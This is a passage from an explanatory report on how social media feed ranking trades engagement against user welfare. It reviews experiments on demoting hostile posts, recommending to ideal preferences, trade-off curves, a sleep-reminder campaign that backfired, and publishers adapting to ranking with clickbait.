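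When the researchers later asked people about the whole week, they found no significant difference in how often people remembered feeling angry or sad while reading social media. Either the feelings faded quickly, or people couldn't recall them accurately enough to reveal a difference. A team that counts negative emotions as part of welfare would have to decide whether many brief moments of anger matter if people don't remember them.

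#### Did the calmer feed lose engagement?

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any measure of engagement, but their estimates don't rule out a loss. When they demoted hostile posts, the share of posts that people liked fell from 4.96% to 4.15%, and the share they reposted fell from 0.74% to 0.46%. A platform would consider these relative drops of 16% and 38% serious if they were real. When the researchers added hostile posts, both rates rose. The number of daily visits hardly differed.

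The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news report on the published version, describes a slight loss of engagement, with people spending less time on X and liking fewer posts. The preprint's estimates are in the same direction, so the two accounts differ mainly in how certain the loss is. The researchers have published each participant's time on X, views, likes and reposts from before and during the change, so others can check the results.

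Replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones might reduce engagement only slightly. In an exploratory analysis, people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Replacing the hostile posts with non-political ones, such as holiday photographs, might therefore reduce engagement more.

One week is too short to tell whether people would get used to a calmer feed. The platforms' systems may not adjust to users' preference for one. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports that during the earlier six-week experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the platforms kept selecting as many toxic posts for participants' feeds as before. People who want a calmer feed would therefore have to keep such an extension running.

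### Recommending what people wish they wanted to read

Demoting hostile posts imposes the researchers' idea of a better feed. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, instead based recommendations on each reader's own ideals.

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. People rated how much they would "actually" want to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these ratings to train two sets of models, which could predict both ratings for ten of the articles from someone's reactions to the other 42.

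In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts. The system then recommended each person one of the ten remaining articles, chosen either at random or by a model that predicted their actual or ideal preferences. For example, the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a salacious story about a paternity scandal, while the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips.

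Everyone had to read an article, either the recommended one or a random one from the ten. Whatever they chose, they then read and rated the recommended article, so the ratings include those from people who would rather have skipped it. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model disagreed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale, and the last column is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming the two groups were the same size.

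| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

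People were less likely to choose articles that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them. They were also willing to pay slightly more for the service. Khambatta and colleagues had predicted this pattern, and 10 of their 11 predictions were correct.

These effects are much larger than any in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, partly because the questions were about an article people had just finished. The differences would be smaller across all readers, since the two kinds of model often agreed. If the three groups were equally large, the models disagreed for about 58% of people. Switching everyone from one kind of model to the other would then lower the share choosing the recommended article by about 7 percentage points instead of 12, and make people feel better off by about 0.21 SD instead of 0.37.

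If a tester expresses enjoyment and feeling better off in standard deviations and combines them into one weighted score, the ideal-preference recommendations score higher unless enjoyment gets more than about 58% of the weight. Neither measure tests whether readers learned anything true.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to news feeds. It had only ten articles to recommend, so a few of them could account for much of the difference. People may say that financial advice left them better off because that seems the respectable answer. The actual-preference model predicted what people said they wanted to read, whereas a real engagement feed learns from what they click. Intending to use a service again is also weaker evidence than coming back. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence that recommendations can leave readers feeling better off while drawing fewer clicks.

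### Rankings that improve people's judgments

Ranking can also make beliefs more accurate, at least in a controlled setting. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,500 participants in two waves. The experiment used collaborative filtering, a common method that selects posts for each person based on other people's reactions. Changing how the system sampled and ranked posts altered what participants came to believe.

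*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports that bridging-based ranking can help people reach a consensus, while "intelligence-based" ranking can make individual and group judgments more accurate. A group can agree on something false, so a designer has to choose between these aims or balance them.

The improvement in accuracy contrasts with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where even the feed with added news did not raise quiz scores. This may be because posts in a controlled experiment are most of what participants see on a question, while someone who gets an extra minute of news a day on Facebook also gets information from television, friends and other websites. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, and in the first hours after an explosion or an election, nobody can yet tell a platform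 which posts are right.

The diversified Bluesky feed described earlier gave people a more accurate idea of how others viewed toxic posts, according to Northwestern University. This is the best sign of more accurate beliefs on a live platform, but those beliefs are about other users, not the news.

### The results by study

Four of the five feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were designed to reduce polarisation, and so was the feed that demoted hostile posts on X. None of these experiments ranked a live feed by how each story would affect its reader's knowledge or mood. The welfare effects in the table are therefore mostly side effects, and a feed built to improve either might do better.

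| Study | Aim | Change in content | Welfare outcome | Engagement outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues: added news | More knowledge | Reliable news in up to 15% of the feed | Experience −0.068 SD; no significant change in knowledge or well-being | Facebook −0.38 minutes a day; no significant change on X or Reddit |
| Stray and colleagues: bridging posts up, toxic posts down | Less polarisation | Same posts in a new order | No significant change in experience, knowledge or well-being | Facebook −0.37, X +0.48 and Reddit −0.22 minutes a day |
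| Stray and colleagues: other three feeds | Less polarisation | Bridging posts promoted, or political posts replaced | Experience −0.064 SD with the stereotype feed; no other significant change | From −0.51 to +0.36 minutes a day on X |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Less polarisation | 91% fewer hostile political posts | Anger −5.1 and sadness −3.7 points out of 100 while reading; no significant change in later recall | Fewer likes and reposts, but not significantly |
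| Khambatta and colleagues | Ideal preferences | One article chosen to fit the reader's ideals | Felt better off, +0.37 SD; enjoyment −0.26 SD | 40% chose the article, against 52% |
| Burton and colleagues | Consensus or accuracy | Posts sampled and ranked in new ways | More accurate judgments with intelligence-based ranking | No test on a live platform |

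## Judging the size of the trade-off

Once a company has tested several feeds, it has to decide how much engagement to give up for how much welfare. It can start by plotting each feed's effect on engagement against its effect on welfare. Suppose a news app has tested five feeds against its current one, with these invented results:

| Feed | Days of use per reader | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0 |
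| A | +0.5% | +0.01 SD |
| B | −0.5% | +0.03 SD |
| C | −2.0% | +0.045 SD |
| D | −2.5% | +0.03 SD |
| E | +1.0% | −0.02 SD |

Feed D is a poor choice whatever the company values, because B gives readers the same welfare and reduces use less. The current feed is also a poor choice, because A does better on both measures. The other four feeds form the trade-off curve. Moving from E to A reduces use by 0.17% for each 0.01 SD of welfare gained. The reduction for the same gain is 0.5% from A to B and 1% from B to C.

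Because the current feed lies inside the curve, the app can move to A and improve welfare without losing any use. Comparing B only with the current feed would hide this. Moving from the current feed to B reduces use by 0.17% per 0.01 SD of welfare gained, but for a company that had already adopted A, the further step to B would reduce use by three times as much per 0.01 SD.

Chance also affects the chart. If several feeds are equally good, the one with the luckiest results will appear furthest out and seem to define the curve. The company should therefore retest A on new readers before concluding that the improvement involves no trade-off.

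### Sketching the rest of the curve

A company can test only a few feeds, but it can estimate the curve between them from its own predictions. Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, shows that the curve is part of an ellipse if the feed shows a fixed number of items and the two predictions for each item follow a joint bell curve. The shape depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted engagement and predicted welfare. With both predictions in standard deviations and the formula S = (1 − λ)e + λw, the results are

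Engagement = (1 − λ + λρ) / L

Welfare = (λ + (1 − λ)ρ) / L

where L = √((1 − λ)² + λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρ). Each result is a share of the most that any ranking could gain over a random selection of items. The table gives engagement first and welfare second.

| Correlation, ρ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100%, 80% | 99%, 87% | 95%, 95% |
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 97%, 24% | 71%, 71% |
| −0.3 | 100%, −30% | 97%, −5% | 59%, 59% |

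The choice of weight matters a great deal when the correlation is zero or negative, but hardly at all when it is high, because ranking for either aim then favours the same stories. In every row, though, the first step to λ = 0.2 gives up at most about 3% of the engagement gain. A platform whose feed already includes clickbait penalties and survey predictions has probably taken that step, so further gains in welfare will require giving up more engagement.

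The curve also depends on how accurate the company's models are. As a model becomes more accurate, its predictions differ more between items and the curve moves outwards. A large measured trade-off may therefore mean only that the company predicts welfare badly. Cunningham adds that a company can change its results more by moving staff between teams than by adjusting weights within one team's product. A test that changes only λ doesn't measure what the company could gain by moving engineers from click prediction to welfare prediction.

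### How much welfare is free?

The size of the trade-off seems to depend on what the feed demotes. According to Cunningham, in Facebook's experiments, demoting clickbait, copied posts and links to pages full of advertisements mostly increased long-run retention, while demoting abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics often reduced it. A platform may therefore be able to remove misleading headlines without losing users in the long run, but it may lose some if it makes political news less hostile.

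A quality score can improve retention even if it is only weakly related to retention. Predicted engagement alone overestimates how much clickbait helps retention, and the quality score corrects for that. Suppose an item's effect on retention correlates at 0.3 with predicted engagement and at 0.1 with quality, and that engagement and quality correlate at −0.3. By Cunningham's formula, the best prediction of retention then gives quality about 37% of the combined weight.

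If such gains exist, one reason platforms haven't already taken them is that the right weights are hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues explain that estimating the weights by experiment takes many large, long tests, while differences between users bias estimates from ordinary usage data. Another reason is political. In 2020, Facebook told engineers on its News Feed to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" because it didn't want to appear to judge content.

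A simulation suggests that a feed may be able to provide only a small part of the possible welfare gain without reducing engagement. Pisani and colleagues used their model of Italian Twitter to design a feed that increased retweets, spread users' attention over more sources and made audiences overlap more. Its gains in variety and overlap were only about a tenth of those from a chronological feed, which reduced retweets. Variety is not the same as welfare, so this result only illustrates the possibility.

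### Stating the price and its uncertainty

The exchange rate is the engagement lost for each unit of welfare gained. If a feed raises welfare by 0.04 SD (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.06) and lowers use by 1.2% (0.4% to 2.0%), the exchange rate is 0.3% of use per 0.01 SD of welfare. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives 0.10% to 0.69% if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The errors are often related because both estimates come from the same readers. The team can allow for this by redrawing readers at random from its data thousands of times and recalculating the ratio each time.

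Companies that value welfare differently can use this range to decide whether to adopt the feed. A company that would give up 0.7% of use for a 0.01 SD gain in welfare can adopt it with some confidence, and one that would give up less than 0.1% can reject it. A company in between needs a larger test. If the interval for welfare includes zero, the ratio of lost use to welfare gained has no upper limit, because the feed might lose readers without improving welfare. The team should then report the two effects separately.

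As with welfare, "no significant loss" of engagement doesn't mean no loss. The experiment that demoted hostile posts on X found no significant change in reposts, although the estimated drop was 38%.

Ruling out a small loss in use can take more readers than measuring welfare. Suppose days of use vary between readers with a standard deviation of 60% of the average. Even if the feed has no effect on use, the team needs about 56,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 1% loss. If earlier use correlates at 0.8 with later use, adjusting for it cuts this to about 20,000 in each group.

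### When the cost changes with time

Ranking for quality can appear to reduce engagement after a month even if it increases engagement in the long run. In Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms, described earlier, users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. Switching off the penalties for clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the most difference. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% at first but recovered within three months.

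Both cases support the idea that readers slowly learn whether a feed is worth their time, but the evidence is weak. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month Facebook result from a leaked document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't report the size of the later fall, a margin of error or when the effect reversed. The YouTube figures come from a YouTube engineering executive quoted in a business book, where successes are more likely to appear than failures. YouTube's 0.5% drop could also have been partly noise.

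The Facebook case is the stronger of the two because it had a randomly chosen comparison group, lasted two years, and produced a result that was awkward for a company used to judging changes by short tests. However, both tests concerned clickbait and similar material, so they don't show that readers would come to prefer a feed with more reports on war or fewer hostile posts from friends.

Some losses in engagement grow over time instead of shrinking. When Facebook tested a mostly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 experiments, time spent was an average of 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological holdout saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These feeds and platforms differed, so the figures don't form a single trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a small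 early loss will disappear.

A team that expects a recovery can calculate how long it would take. If a feed lowers use by 0.5% for three months and then raises it by 0.3%, it makes up the loss by the end of month eight. This feed would fail a two-week launch test, but a one-year test would show an average gain of 0.1%.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms keep holdout groups for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and allow independent audits. Publishing every result would matter as much as the 12-month minimum, because outsiders could then see how often losses recover or grow.

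#### Using early signals instead of waiting

Companies can't wait two years before every launch, so they look for early behaviour that predicts later retention. Cunningham quotes a 2015 paper in which Netflix engineers reported that increases in viewing time were strongly correlated with better retention. The engineers judged new algorithms by viewing time over a moderate period and by cancellations.

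An early signal such as clicks can replace long-run retention as a measure only if a ranking change affects retention through that signal, and in the same way as past changes did. Suppose that in a company's past tests, each 1% rise in clicks came with a 0.1% rise in retention, mostly because the tested changes made recommendations more relevant. If a new ranking raises clicks by 3% by promoting misleading headlines, the old relationship predicts a 0.3% rise in retention, but disappointed readers may leave.

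In Facebook's test, the number of posts people saw failed as a signal in this way. A company can check a proposed signal against its old long-term holdouts by testing whether the first month's data would have predicted the final result. It should include tests that removed low-quality content, since a signal that predicts the effects of better matching may not predict the effects of removing such content. Even a signal that predicts retention well does not show whether readers' beliefs are accurate.

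### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

The ranking system changes over time, as readers do, because it learns from whatever a new policy leads people to do. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign to reduce late-night use on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The platform presented the campaign as a service to users' well-being.

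The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. For a random 10% of users, the system raised the scores of the reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues then compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after it ended. Total use rose by 2.18% during the campaign, then stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

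The change to the feed was tiny. An average user gets about 400 videos a day, so one extra reminder is at most 0.25% of a day's recommendations. The actual change was even smaller, because the boost applied only once per person and fewer than a fifth of the boosted group saw a reminder.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Because it rarely showed such videos, it collected little data that could correct the error. The sleep campaign's reminders provided new data, which changed the system's later recommendations. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos gained the most. The share of gaming videos rose by about 4% in relative terms, while the share of current affairs fell by 1.8% during the campaign and 1.3% over the next eight weeks.

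The effect on use is unlikely to be due to chance. The main analysis overstates the precision of the results by treating each person's eight days as separate observations, but both increases would remain clearly significant even if the eight days provided no more information than one. The explanation for the effect is less certain. People who didn't open the app at night were unaffected, as expected, but the researchers only inferred the system's learning from changes in the feed. Seeing a favourite celebrity may also have made people want more entertainment.

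The campaign increased use but failed at its only welfare aim, so a rise in engagement doesn't prove that a welfare policy has avoided a trade-off. Because the study didn't measure sleep or mood, it can't show how much harm the extra use did, if any.

It also shows a limit of the clean test described earlier, which keeps the prediction models fixed and so misses what the system would learn after launch. A company should follow that test with a second one in which the models update as usual, and keep measuring what each group sees. It should train separate models on each group's data. If the groups share a model, data from the new feed can change the control group's feed and make the difference between the groups look smaller.

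### When publishers adapt

An experiment on a few per cent of readers gives publishers almost no reason to change what they write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such experiments therefore miss one of ranking's main effects. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. A feed could make the available news worse even if a three-month experiment found no change in any reader's attitudes.

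If that is right, existing experiments probably understate how much a welfare feed could help readers. Both groups in these experiments get stories from a supply shaped by years of engagement ranking, so there may be few good stories for the welfare feed to promote. Any improvement in the supply would also help the group with the engagement feed, so comparing the two groups would miss that shared benefit.

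Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, describe how this learning could work among ordinary users, who find that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when inaccurate. They report that rewarding accuracy can reduce misinformation while keeping people engaged. That would improve welfare with little or no loss of engagement, but the approach changes the rewards for posting as well as the order of the feed.

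Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, turn the problem into a game:

1. Each publisher decides how much to spend on quality and how many tricks, such as clickbait, to use. Both raise engagement, but tricks are the cheaper way to do it. Readers like quality and dislike tricks.
2. A reader arrives, and the platform recommends the highest-scoring item that the reader would accept.
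3. The reader consumes it if it is at least as good as doing something else.

With a fixed set of items, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement by definition. Once publishers adapt to the ranking, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. It can even leave readers worse off than random recommendations would.

An invented example shows how random recommendations could serve readers better than engagement ranking. A plain story is worth 1 to a reader, each unit of quality adds 1, and each unit of tricks subtracts 1. Tricks cost publishers nothing, so under engagement ranking publishers add them until any more would make readers refuse the story. A story with 2 units of quality therefore gets 3 units of tricks and is worth 0 to the reader. Under random recommendations, publishers gain nothing from quality or tricks, so readers get plain stories worth 1 each.

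In the model, better stories tend to contain more tricks, because readers will put up with more tricks to read a better story. Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern in Twitter data. So a tester should not assume that a well-reported story has an honest headline.

This model implies that experiments on individuals overstate the engagement a quality feed would lose, because they hold the supply of content fixed, and engagement ranking does best under that condition. They also understate the gain in welfare. But the result applies to a platform that can measure quality perfectly, which the researchers call an ideal. Readers in the model also know what an item is worth before they open it. News readers often don't, so tricks could do more harm than they do in the model.

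Two other responses would bias experiments in the opposite direction. If publishers learn to imitate whatever the welfare score rewards, the feed will do less good after launch than it did in the test. And if readers like and comment less, the people who post may lose interest, and others would then use the platform less. A test on scattered individuals misses most of that loss. Cunningham says platforms will accept slightly lower retention in an experiment to get more engagement, partly because one user's likes and comments make the service more valuable to others.

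We don't know how fast publishers would respond to a ranking change. Lee and Sundaram cite research in which demoting people's posts didn't discourage them from posting the same kind of content. Newspapers that depend on traffic may respond more than individuals. A platform could test this by announcing a ranking change for one topic, such as health, and comparing what publishers produce on that topic and on others over the following year.

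### Who gains and who pays

A single exchange rate treats the feed's costs and benefits as if they all fell on one person. The simulation that Lee and Sundaram built to test their auction separates four interests:

| Group | What counts as its welfare | Feed that serves it best |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Interest in the posts seen, minus the effort of reading them | Most interesting posts first, then a dull one when the reader should stop |
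| Posters | The value they place on the attention they receive | Auction in which posters bid for places |
| The platform | Number of posts seen | Most interesting posts first |
| Society | Quality of the posts seen, such as freedom from misinformation | Highest-quality posts first |

No feed was best for everyone. The auction gave posters about 31% more welfare than the other feeds on three artificial networks, and 36% more on a network built from real email records. But taxing people who posted low-quality content only modestly raised the average quality of what users saw.

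The most direct conflict is between readers and the platform, because the platform gains from every post seen, including those that aren't worth the effort of reading. In the simulation, reading the first four posts takes 0, 0.25, 1 and 2.25 units of effort. Suppose a reader values every post at 1 but counts only 40% of the effort ahead when deciding whether to continue. With the feed that is best for the platform, this reader sees four posts, which are worth 4 in total and take 3.5 in effort, for a net gain of 0.5.

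The readers' feed puts a duller post, worth 0.8, in third place. The reader stops there because 0.8 is less than 40% of 2.25. The reader gains 2.8 − 1.25, or 1.55, which is triple the previous benefit, and the platform loses a quarter of its views.

The size of the trade-off depends on who uses the feed, and the conflict is greatest for people with moderate self-control. People who count the full effort of reading stop at the right point under either feed, while those who count almost none of it read nearly everything regardless of the order. These results come from small artificial networks with assumed behaviour, so they show where interests can conflict but not how large the conflict would be in a real news app.

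Publishers' interests also differ. If a welfare feed replaces a clickbait site's stories with a local newspaper's, total clicks may fall only slightly while the clickbait site loses most of its traffic. A platform can show this by reporting the change in views for each type of publisher alongside the total.

Averages can hide large differences between readers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Several platforms at their workshop often saw large differences by country, age or how much people used the product, though others rarely did. Lost engagement hurts the company, but it benefits readers who say they wanted to spend less time on the feed and harms those who use it less because they can no longer find their local news.
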